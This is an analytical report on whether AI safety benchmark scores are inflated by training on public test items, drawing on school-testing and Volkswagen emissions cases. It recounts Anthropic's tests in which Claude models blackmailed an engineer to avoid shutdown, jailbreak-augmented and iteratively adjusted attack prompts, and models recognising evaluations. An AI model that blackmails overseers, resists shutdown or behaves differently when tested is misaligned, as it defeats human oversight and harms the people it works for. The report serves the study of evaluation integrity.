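AIR-BENCH 2024 is a public list of harmful requests covering 314 kinds of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) presents a replacement, published in July 2026. A program searches official sources for new AI rules and has so far added 21 kinds of risk, and language models write new requests for every kind. The project tested 14 models on English requests from both versions. An AI judge gave each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full help, so a higher average means a safer model. The table shows some of the results.

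| Model | AIR-BENCH 2024 | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

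The average score across all 14 models fell by 0.06. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, two Chinese models, fell by about 0.2 (20 points on a 100-point scale). According to the paper, the largest drops occurred among the more compliant models, but these models were more compliant only by their new scores. On the old list, Kimi K2 was the second safest of the 12 models that the judge scored on their own answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 was sixth. One would expect this pattern if the two models had trained on the old list, which had been public for about a year or more when they came out.

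One would also expect the gap if the new requests happened to exploit a weakness that these two models have and most others lack. The project's aim was to write requests that were harder to refuse, and lower scores counted as a success. Half of the new requests contain an added technique for getting round refusals. The plain half would have made a fairer comparison with the old list, but the paper reports only combined scores for the two halves.

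Llama 3 8B can help separate the explanations, though only roughly. Meta released it in April 2024, three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared, so it can't have been trained on the list. Its score on the old list was almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2's, and its score fell by 0.09 on the new set. With Llama 3 8B as the reference model, DeepSeek V3.2 has an excess gap of 0.11. The excess gap is 0.18 with GPT-4o as the reference, which also first came out before the list, although OpenAI updated it later. Both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, since the new set has 670 English requests. But two reference models, with results 0.07 apart, are too few to estimate how much harder the new requests are for a model like DeepSeek V3.2.

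Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 on both versions because filters in their developers' online services blocked every request before it reached the model. Their gap of zero therefore doesn't show how the models themselves would respond. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on any list of harmful requests, and the paper didn't measure how many harmless requests these filters block. They probably block quite a few, because they stopped even the requests for professional advice, which several of the other models answered every time.

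The project also translated its new requests into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and averaged 0.53 over all four languages, which implies about 0.49 in the other three. It had lost only 0.02 between the old and new English lists. The English requests and their translations were equally new, so memorization of a public list can't explain the 0.16 drop. Safety training can carry over badly to requests that look different from the training examples, and on a public list this weakness would produce a gap even if the developer had never seen the test.

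The practical effect of a gap depends on the kind of harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their chat data, about 7.9 messages in 1,000 concerned violence or extremism and 0.5 in 1,000 concerned self-harm. If a model refused real requests as often as test requests, a refusal rate inflated by 20 points would hide about 1.6 harmful answers on violence or extremism and 0.1 on self-harm per 1,000 messages of all kinds. The calculation leaves out severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between more and less serious harm.

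### Filters that screen requests

A much larger gap appears in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. Filters are separate models that decide whether to block each request. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points. Young suggested that the filters might have been trained on the public prompts and recommended judging filters by how well they handle new ones.

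The two sets differ in more than novelty. The paper says that its 1,300 public prompts came from three collections, but these contain only 900. The reported accuracies make sense only if the 1,300 include about 500 harmless prompts, whereas just 10 of the new prompts are harmless. A filter that lets nearly everything through gets almost all the harmless ones right, which raises its public score and creates a gap. (The prompt counts are unreliable in any case. The five sources in the paper's own list add up to 1,545, which is 100 too many.)

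The paper gives each filter's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which is enough to remove the effect of the mix of the two. The last three columns below are based on the assumption that each filter was as accurate on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Filter | Reported gap | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Gap on harmful prompts |
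|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84% | 38% | 46 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 34% | 25% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 50% | 49% | 2 |

The reported 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears on harmful prompts, because the filter missed about four in five of them whether or not they were public. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which seemed to generalise best, caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, which is not much better than chance. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a filter works well.

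The three filters that did well on the public prompts still have gaps of 39 to 61 points, but much of this is probably because the new prompts are harder. Young wrote them to disguise harmful aims as ordinary professional requests, expecting that filters would miss them. Together, the filters misjudged 9% to 28% of the most direct public requests, depending on the category, and 55% to 57% of the prompts in two collections of more elaborate public attacks. They misjudged 77% to 97% of the prompts in the five main new groups. If the filters had simply memorized whatever was public, they should have done better on the elaborate attacks, some of which had been circulating since 2022.

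The ranking gives some reason to suspect Qwen3Guard in particular. It was the best filter on harmful public prompts but caught fewer of the new ones than WildGuard or either Granite filter. The harder ImageNet test, by contrast, barely changed the order of the models. Qwen3Guard's drop from first place into the middle probably means it learned something specific to the public prompts, though with 135 harmful new prompts the margin of error on each catch rate is about 8 points. Young concedes that the study can't prove contamination, and that differences in style or real differences in ability could also explain the gaps.

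Wedd (2026), in *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, made a similar comparison using about 60 public prompts and about 60 new ones. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, complied with 15% of the public requests and 98% of the new ones. Wedd acknowledges that the new requests were different in kind and more sophisticated, so this comparison has the same flaw.

### AILuminate and its hidden half

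A random split would avoid most of these problems, and one large safety test uses one. MLCommons, an industry association that runs standard tests of AI systems, built AILuminate to grade chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate* how 24,000 prompts, bought from three suppliers, were divided at random into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can use the practice set to find problems. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for grading. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to see whether models do worse on them.

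With this many prompts, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 1% unsafe answers on the practice prompts versus about 1.4% on the official ones. The top grade, Excellent, requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, or about 12 in 12,000, so even tiny differences could matter to a developer.

But no one seems to have published a comparison of practice and official scores. Ghosh and colleagues report none, and MLCommons publishes grades only for the official test. MLCommons could publish both scores for each model without releasing any prompts. This would be the first measurement of a gap on a large safety test whose two halves were designed to be equally difficult.

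Even a gap of zero would not rule out gaming, because the suppliers could write several prompts as variations on one idea, and a random draw will often put some of these in the practice set and others in the official one. A developer that trained on the practice prompts would then improve on both sets, as happened in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger's team. A better check would use prompts from a supplier that contributed nothing to the practice set.

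MLCommons' rules try to prevent such training, with uneven results. According to the paper's risk register, the licence forbids developers to train on the sample prompts. Yet the paper also says that a tenth of the practice set is available under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source, which seems to conflict with the ban. MLCommons had not added canary data, which is text planted so that testers can later check whether a model trained on it, and it did not search the internet for leaked prompts.

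AILuminate also tests models against a fairly mild threat. Its prompts imitate people who ask once for something harmful, either directly or with a little knowledge of AI safety. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, which used software to adjust attacks after each failure. Prompts that had worked 8% of the time worked 78% of the time after fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A model with identical scores on the practice and official sets may therefore be much less safe against a persistent attacker than its scores suggest.

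Another pilot study, on models that read images, shows why weak reference models are less useful on safety tests. Some openly available models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A model that doesn't understand the questions does badly on an ability test but may get nearly full marks on a safety test. If a new list is written in a more complicated way, an old model may appear to become safer while a newer one appears to become less safe. A tester who used the old model to correct for difficulty would then overestimate how much the newer model's public score was inflated.

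### A developer that trained towards its own test

In the studies so far, researchers had to guess what was in a model's training data, but Anthropic knew because it had chosen the data itself. In 2025 it published tests in which a model acts as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and can protect itself or its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this behaviour. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training on large amounts of text came before the tests were published and so did not include the scenarios.

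Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team then had Claude generate thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted the temptation. Although the examples were very close to the test, misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the team prompted the model to explain its ethical reasoning in the examples, the rate fell to 3%. Almost tripling the training text lowered it to about 1%.

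Judged by the test alone, the problem would have seemed nearly solved. But the training had not improved results on Anthropic's separate automated audits, which check a model for many other kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

The experiment compares each test with itself before and after training, so a difference in difficulty between the audits and the blackmail scenarios can't explain why one result improved so much and the other did not. The team also trained another copy of the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This data looked much less like the test, yet about 3 million tokens of it lowered misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases had, and the model did better on the audits too.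 In a different experiment, documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the imitation cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These models include one that Anthropic trained on close imitations of the test and others that it didn't, and a buyer can't tell them apart by the score alone.

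This is the clearest demonstration by a developer that training can raise a safety score without making a model much safer in general. However, Anthropic designed both the test and the audits, an AI carries out the audits, and the experiments used an older version of them on small and medium-sized models. The audits also cover a finite list of problems, so they may have missed some benefits of the training. Still, a company has little reason to invent a result that casts doubt on its own scores.

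The same work suggests that contamination can affect safety tests differently from ability tests. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude misbehaved partly because it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AIs in science fiction. If so, reading about a safety test could make a model do worse on it, because articles about the test describe models behaving badly. Reading the answers to an arithmetic test, by contrast, can only help. Contamination of a safety test may therefore produce a gap in either direction, and a model that does better on fresh questions may still have seen the public ones.

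### China's examination before release

In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a safety assessment before release. The current national standard for this assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

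According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse. The tester draws 300 of them, and the service must refuse at least 95%. The standard also requires a bank of at least 500 legitimate questions, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of the 300 drawn from it. A general bank covers 31 kinds of safety risk, and companies must also maintain a list of banned keywords.

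The bank of legitimate questions is a good idea that AILuminate and AIR-BENCH lack. A filter that blocked everything, like the ones that gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 their perfect scores, would fail it. But including legitimate questions doesn't stop a company from training on the banks. Drawing 300 questions from 500 protects the exam only if the company doesn't know any of the 500. A company that compiles the banks or sees them beforehand can train its model to refuse one list and answer the other, and the model will then pass whichever questions the tester draws.

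Chinese regulators may not regard this as cheating. If the rules aim to stop a service from ever answering certain known questions, a model that has learned to refuse those questions complies. A passing score is misleading only when someone treats it as evidence of how the model handles other questions. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

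One group of requests in *AIR-BENCH Live* covers "disrupting social order", which the test marks as a category found only in Chinese rules. If preparing for the Chinese exam taught models to handle new requests of this kind, Chinese models should score higher than the others here. Instead, Qwen3-235B scored 0.77, Kimi K2 0.74 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.61, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00, Grok 4.3 0.84 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.83. This is only weak evidence that the preparation carried over poorly, because the Chinese standard applies to services, which may have filters that the tested models lacked. The requests also came from an American model and may not match what a Chinese official would consider social disorder.

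### When safety training becomes gaming

Companies teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of those requests with good refusals. Training on the questions in an ability test is plainly cheating, because the questions don't matter in themselves. Published harmful requests do matter, because people with bad intentions can copy them, so it would be negligent not to train a model to refuse them.

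On this view, training on a public list is never gaming, because the model now refuses requests it used to answer, so the improved score is real. It is like a software company fixing a reported security hole. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree. They think training directly on a test is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular way of getting round a model's refusals. A filter like Qwen3Guard would be little use if its makers had ignored known attacks.

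The opposite view is that the list is a sample, like Koretz's school tests, and that training on it spoils the sample. A developer that trains on 500 requests fixes those 500 problems but can no longer use them to estimate how many others remain. AILuminate's rules reflect this view. They discourage any technique that raises the score without a matching increase in safety, such as studying the listed topics and tuning the system to refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules, even by accident, can get a developer permanently banned.

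The two views are compatible, because the first is about training and the second is about reporting. A developer can train on a public list, say so, and measure safety with requests that it has kept out of training. Nothing about this is gaming. A developer can also game a test through targeted training alone, if it then advertises the score. So a usable criterion should look at what the developer claims for the score as well as what it trained on:

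*Training towards a safety test becomes gaming when the developer presents the score as evidence about requests it did not train on, while knowing that the improvement does not carry over to them or having deliberately avoided finding out.*

Under this criterion, a developer who used a public collection of safety examples without realising that it contained test questions has an inflated score but has not gamed the test. A Chinese company that trains on its question banks and claims only to have passed the exam has not gamed it either. It would be gaming if the company or its government cited the pass to foreigners as proof that the model is safe in general. It would be fair to say that Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate showed that Anthropic had fixed blackmail in scenarios of that kind. Offering the rate as a sign of good character in general would have been gaming once the audits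 had suggested otherwise, and Anthropic explicitly warns against that reading in its published account.

Whether an improvement carries over is something that a developer can measure, by testing the model before and after the training on both the public list and an untouched set. A convenient measure is

carry-over = share of failures removed on the untouched set ÷ share of failures removed on the public list

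Suppose a model answers 20% of the harmful requests on the public list before training and 2% afterwards, a 90% reduction in failures. If failures on the untouched set fall from 30% to 6%, an 80% reduction, the carry-over is 80% divided by 90%, or about 0.9. If they fall only to 27%, the carry-over is about 0.1, and with 1,000 requests that small improvement could be luck. Because the carry-over compares percentage reductions, the two sets need not be exactly as hard as each other. In Anthropic's experiment, training on the imitation cases removed about 95% of the failures on the test, but the audits detected no reduction, so the carry-over was close to zero.

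No particular carry-over value separates honest training from gaming. A repair for one narrow problem should have low carry-over, which does no harm if the developer describes the repair as narrow. Carry-over also depends heavily on the choice of untouched set. If the set closely resembles the public list, as AILuminate's official set resembles its practice set, training on the pattern of the questions will look like general improvement. If it is too different, honest training will look useless. A reasonable compromise is to cover the same harms with requests by other writers, in several formats and languages. The set should also include harmless questions on the same topics, because otherwise a model could get high carry-over by refusing to discuss those topics at all.

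The criterion is harder for outsiders to apply because they rarely have the version of a model from just before its safety training and can't see what the developer knew. They can compare successive public releases, although these differ in many other ways. If a model's refusals on a famous public list improve sharply from one release to the next while its refusals on private requests hardly change, that is a good reason to ask the developer for its training records.

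## School examinations and car emissions, where such gaps have exposed cheating

A tester who sees a suspicious gap in an AI model's scores can rarely make the developer share its training records. School districts and car regulators have dealt with similar gaps for decades and have sometimes found the cause. Investigators concluded that people had cheated in Chicago's schools in 2002 and at Volkswagen in 2015. Many other gaps seem to have come from teaching or engineering that broke no rules.

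### An old test given beside the new one

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor city school district that took part only on condition of anonymity. The district published each school's results on a high-stakes commercial multiple-choice test. It used what the researchers call Test C until 1986, then switched to the similar Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

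The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the score of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade.

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, partly because Test B compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. Three years later they had recovered, but on the old test the 1990 pupils were about four months behind those of 1986. Both groups answered the same questions on the same scale, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. A change in the pupil population probably can't either, because the schools' average share of minority pupils had hardly changed.

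About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. After the researchers put the two on comparable national norms, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile in mathematics on Test B and the 51st on Test C. The median was also lower on Test C in vocabulary, at the 35th percentile compared with the 48th, and slightly lower in reading, at the 38th compared with the 42nd.

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so a few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave about 135 other pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions but the same design. These pupils' median score in mathematics was at the 78th percentile both times, and in reading and vocabulary it changed by only two points. Low effort therefore can't have mattered much, unless the extra practice offset it, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

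The second version served as a fresh parallel test set, and there was no gap between the scores on the two versions. Whatever the schools had done to raise scores on Test B also worked on new questions in the same style, much as training on half of MuSR raised Olmo 3's score on the other half. The matching scores are also evidence against crude cheating, because pupils should have done worse on the second version if teachers had corrected the answer sheets or taught the actual questions.

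The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. Because such questions are harder for anyone, they first gave the test in two other districts and used the results to convert its scores to Test B's scale. Those districts served the same purpose as reference models in AI tests. Pupils in the original district still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading than they had on Test B.

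*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, argues that the evidence for score inflation is thin. It lists this study as one of three main pieces of evidence and notes that the study names neither the district nor the tests. The anonymity is a weakness because outsiders cannot examine the tests, but a later study found a similar pattern in a whole state using public data.

### Texas against the national assessment

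In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state exam called the TAAS to graduate from high school, and their scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils across the country, with no consequences for them or their schools.

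Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state's test, the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, the national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others. A gain of 0.49 would lift an average pupil to about the 69th percentile of the earlier group, and a gain of 0.15 to about the 56th. The NAEP gains in Texas were about the same as those nationwide.

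Comparing gains is safer in one respect than comparing scores, because a difference in difficulty between the tests cancels out if it is the same every year. The effect of low effort on NAEP also cancels out if pupils' effort stays about the same from year to year.

Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three tests other than the state exam, the TAAS. Two were in science and one was in mathematics. Schools that did well on one of these tests generally did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, but the correlations between these scores and the schools' TAAS scores were between −0.07 and 0.21. In AI, contamination seems to raise scores without much changing the order of the models, but here the schools ranked quite differently on the state exam than on every other test. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in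 one part of the state.

### Why inflation isn't dishonesty

Klein and colleagues say they don't know what caused the difference between TAAS and NAEP results, but they think it plausible that schools spent a lot of class time on narrow preparation. Texas published the questions after each exam, and the next year's questions looked much the same. A teacher could work through last year's paper with a class openly, probably with the principal's approval. This involves no lying, but the resulting scores overstate how well the pupils read.

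Some of the difference may be real learning. The TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP a national one, so Texas pupils could have improved at things only the TAAS tested. Cheating is also possible, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases in Texas. But their main comparison used statewide averages, which can't distinguish doctored answer sheets from drilling because both raise the average.

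### The Chicago retest

Each spring, pupils in Chicago's school district took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which determined which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to find classrooms where an adult had probably tampered with the answers. They looked for unusual jumps in scores and for answer patterns that pupils rarely produce by themselves, such as identical answers across a class or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed the easy ones.

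*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes a retest that year in Chicago's public schools, for which the district let Jacob and Levitt choose the classrooms. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained district staff gave those classes a different version and closely guarded the answer sheets. Familiarity with the exam's style would help students as much on the retest as on the original, but any gains from altered answers should disappear.

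They retested 117 classrooms, 76 suspected of cheating and 41 controls. The table gives average changes in standard score points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. Some classes retook only one subject, and the figures for the random classrooms combine both subjects.

| Classrooms | Number | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
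|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Control: large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Control: chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Without the randomly chosen control classrooms, the suspected teachers could have blamed their classes' losses on the retest conditions. A district official had told The Chicago Reporter in 2001 that pupils rarely do as well on a retest, because it doesn't count and the unfamiliar staff make some of them nervous. The control classrooms faced the same conditions and lost only 2.3 points.

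Luck on the first test could also explain a class's later loss, since some classes picked for large gains will have been lucky. Comparing the suspects with the controls that had large gains tests this explanation, although the match is imperfect in reading, where the suspects had gained 8 points more. In maths, where the two groups had gained almost the same amount, the suspects lost 10.7 points on the retest and the controls lost 3.3. The difference of 7.4 points is about half a year's learning.

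The evidence is also stronger because Jacob and Levitt sorted the classrooms before anyone saw a retest score. If they had looked at the losses first, they could probably have found something odd in the answer sheets of whichever classes had done badly.

The retest was better at identifying a group of cheaters than at proving that any one classroom had cheated. In reading, no control classroom with large gains lost more than 7 points, while over 80% of the most suspicious classrooms did. The other suspicious classrooms had losses within the range of the apparently honest ones. In maths, the most suspicious group kept a gain of 19.3 points, above the district average of 16.9, and Jacob and Levitt think some of its classes had made large real gains and were wrongly suspected. A block of identical answers, the most eye-catching clue, predicted a class's loss fairly poorly. Correct answers to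 hard questions combined with wrong answers to easy ones predicted it much better.

Before punishing anyone, the district investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest losses, each averaging more than a year's learning, by visiting the schools and examining the answer sheets for erasures. The Chicago Reporter wrote later that year that the district had investigated 14 schools. Six teachers and an aide faced dismissal, and three principals were to be reprimanded for lapses in security. The district had cleared two schools, and five investigations were still under way. In Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat*, Jacob and Levitt reported early signs that cheating had declined in 2003.

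### Volkswagen

The study that exposed Volkswagen's cheating was meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and European road tests had measured much higher NOx emissions than official tests had. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States because the limits there were stricter.

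For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on five routes in California. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for NOx, and the other 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, both emitted about half the limit.

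The report contains no accusation of cheating, and its conclusions cover only the three cars. It examines some innocent causes. Burning soot out of the exhaust filter at most doubled NOx from one of the Volkswagens, far too little to explain a 15-fold excess. Hills raised emissions, and the other Volkswagen met the limit at a steady speed on flat motorway. Cold engines normally pollute more, but the official test includes a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, so engine temperature should have made the laboratory results worse than the road results.

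The BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road. But one car from another manufacturer is a much weaker control than 41 classrooms. On the hilly route, the BMW emitted about ten times the limit, so anyone who had tested only that route could have wrongly suspected BMW.

Routine checks had missed the problem. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that carmakers did most of the follow-up testing themselves and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. When regulators asked about the road results, Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it.

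The software was recognising the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals the software used. If these signals matched the official procedure, the car turned its emission controls fully on. Repeating the official test more carefully would only have produced another clean result, so regulators needed tests that the software didn't recognise. Evaluation awareness creates the same problem for AI tests.

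Volkswagen admitted the deception to the EPA and CARB on 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university's report. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, issued on 18 September, says the company did so after the two agencies demanded an explanation. It also says that about 482,000 cars were involved and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit. In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American claims, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. An English judgment published in July 2026 calls the software "plainly" a prohibited defeat device, the legal term for equipment that switches off or weakens emission controls (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

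### The gap that everyone expects

Cars also use more fuel on the road than in official tests, though this is not usually called cheating. ICCT's *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014) cites a finding that European cars' everyday fuel consumption was on average 38% above the official figure in 2013. Such gaps come partly from driving conditions and partly from carmakers preparing for a test whose details they know. An engineer told carsales, an Australian motoring site, that one legal trick is to set the speedometer to read 100 km/h when the car is doing 98. The rules allow some tolerance, and the lower speed improves the fuel figures.

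The speedometer trick exploits a known test, much as a teacher does by drilling the style of an exam, but the car behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, behaved differently during the test. American law prohibits parts that bypass or disable emission controls, and it does not define a defeat device by the size of the gap between test and road results.

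The size of a car's excess emissions is not a reliable sign of cheating. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* classes results as "suspicious" or "extreme" by how high the emissions are. Nearly every model that government authorities tested had at least one suspicious result, and nearly 70% had at least one extreme result, so the "suspicious" label can't single out a cheat. It can't clear the industry either, because if most manufacturers were using illegal software, each would look normal compared with the others. In September 2015, Yacobucci noted that other diesel cars had also exceeded the limits on the road, but that only Volkswagen was accused of using defeat devices.

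### What turned a gap into a finding

In each of these cases, a gap gave people a reason to investigate further. The researchers in the anonymous district and in Texas had good evidence of score inflation but none that tied it to misconduct. In Chicago, that evidence came from the answer sheets, first from odd patterns in the answers and then from erasures. At Volkswagen, it came from the software and the company's admission.

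After Chicago's school district threatened low-scoring schools with probation in 1996, signs of cheating on the reading exam rose by 75% by the following spring, according to the Chicago Reporter's 2001 article. They did not rise in maths, which didn't count towards probation. The pressure therefore probably led to cheating, though these figures don't identify which teachers cheated.

Even with the answer sheets, the district found cheating hard to prove. In the same article, its chief attorney said that proof usually required an eyewitness, and could recall only two cases in which staff had been disciplined. Officials also looked at erasures, and treated it as a sign of cheating if at least 90% of the changed answers had gone from wrong to right. Investigators could use the controlled retest to decide which classrooms to examine first, which made this work more manageable.

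After Volkswagen confessed, similar evidence against it carried more weight. In November 2015, CARB (2015) told the company in a letter that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg had behaved on its special screening tests like the cars with admitted defeat devices. CARB now knew what the cheat looked like in test results and that the company had been willing to use it. The same results from a manufacturer with no history of cheating would have left more room for an innocent explanation.

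Both investigations also depended on the investigator having power over the suspect. The Chicago district employed the teachers and could enter their schools, and a carmaker can't sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate. A government that finds a gap in another country's AI safety results usually has no comparable power over the developer or the state behind it.

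## Government tests of another country's models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese AI models and publishes the results. In 2026 it found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek looked weaker on CAISI's tests, two of which used hidden questions, than in DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI's evaluation is the closest real case to one state checking another's test results. But it covered ability, not safety, and CAISI's figures give little reason to suspect gaming.

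### Two months behind, or eight?

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and published the results on 1 May. CAISI wrote that, according to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's nine tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

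The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data, and DeepSeek's own claims were more modest. Its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) put V4 Pro roughly 3 to 6 months behind the leading models in reasoning. On agent tasks, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was slightly worse than the leading closed models in public tests and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five months old, in internal tests. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by roughly two to five months rather than six.

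DeepSeek doesn't seem to have picked only tests that make its model look good. Its main table gives scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests, and V4 Pro is behind on 13 of them, often by a point or less.

CAISI's estimate of the lag comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school tests. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

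probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI chose the values that best fit its results, then scaled the abilities so that every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 was also at about 800, the top American score rose by about 460 points in eight months, so 28 points correspond to only half a month. The choice of tests adds more uncertainty. The formula assumes that a stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, but V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and trailed it by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and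 ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in its results table. A different mix of subjects would have given a different number of months.

### From a public coding test to a private one

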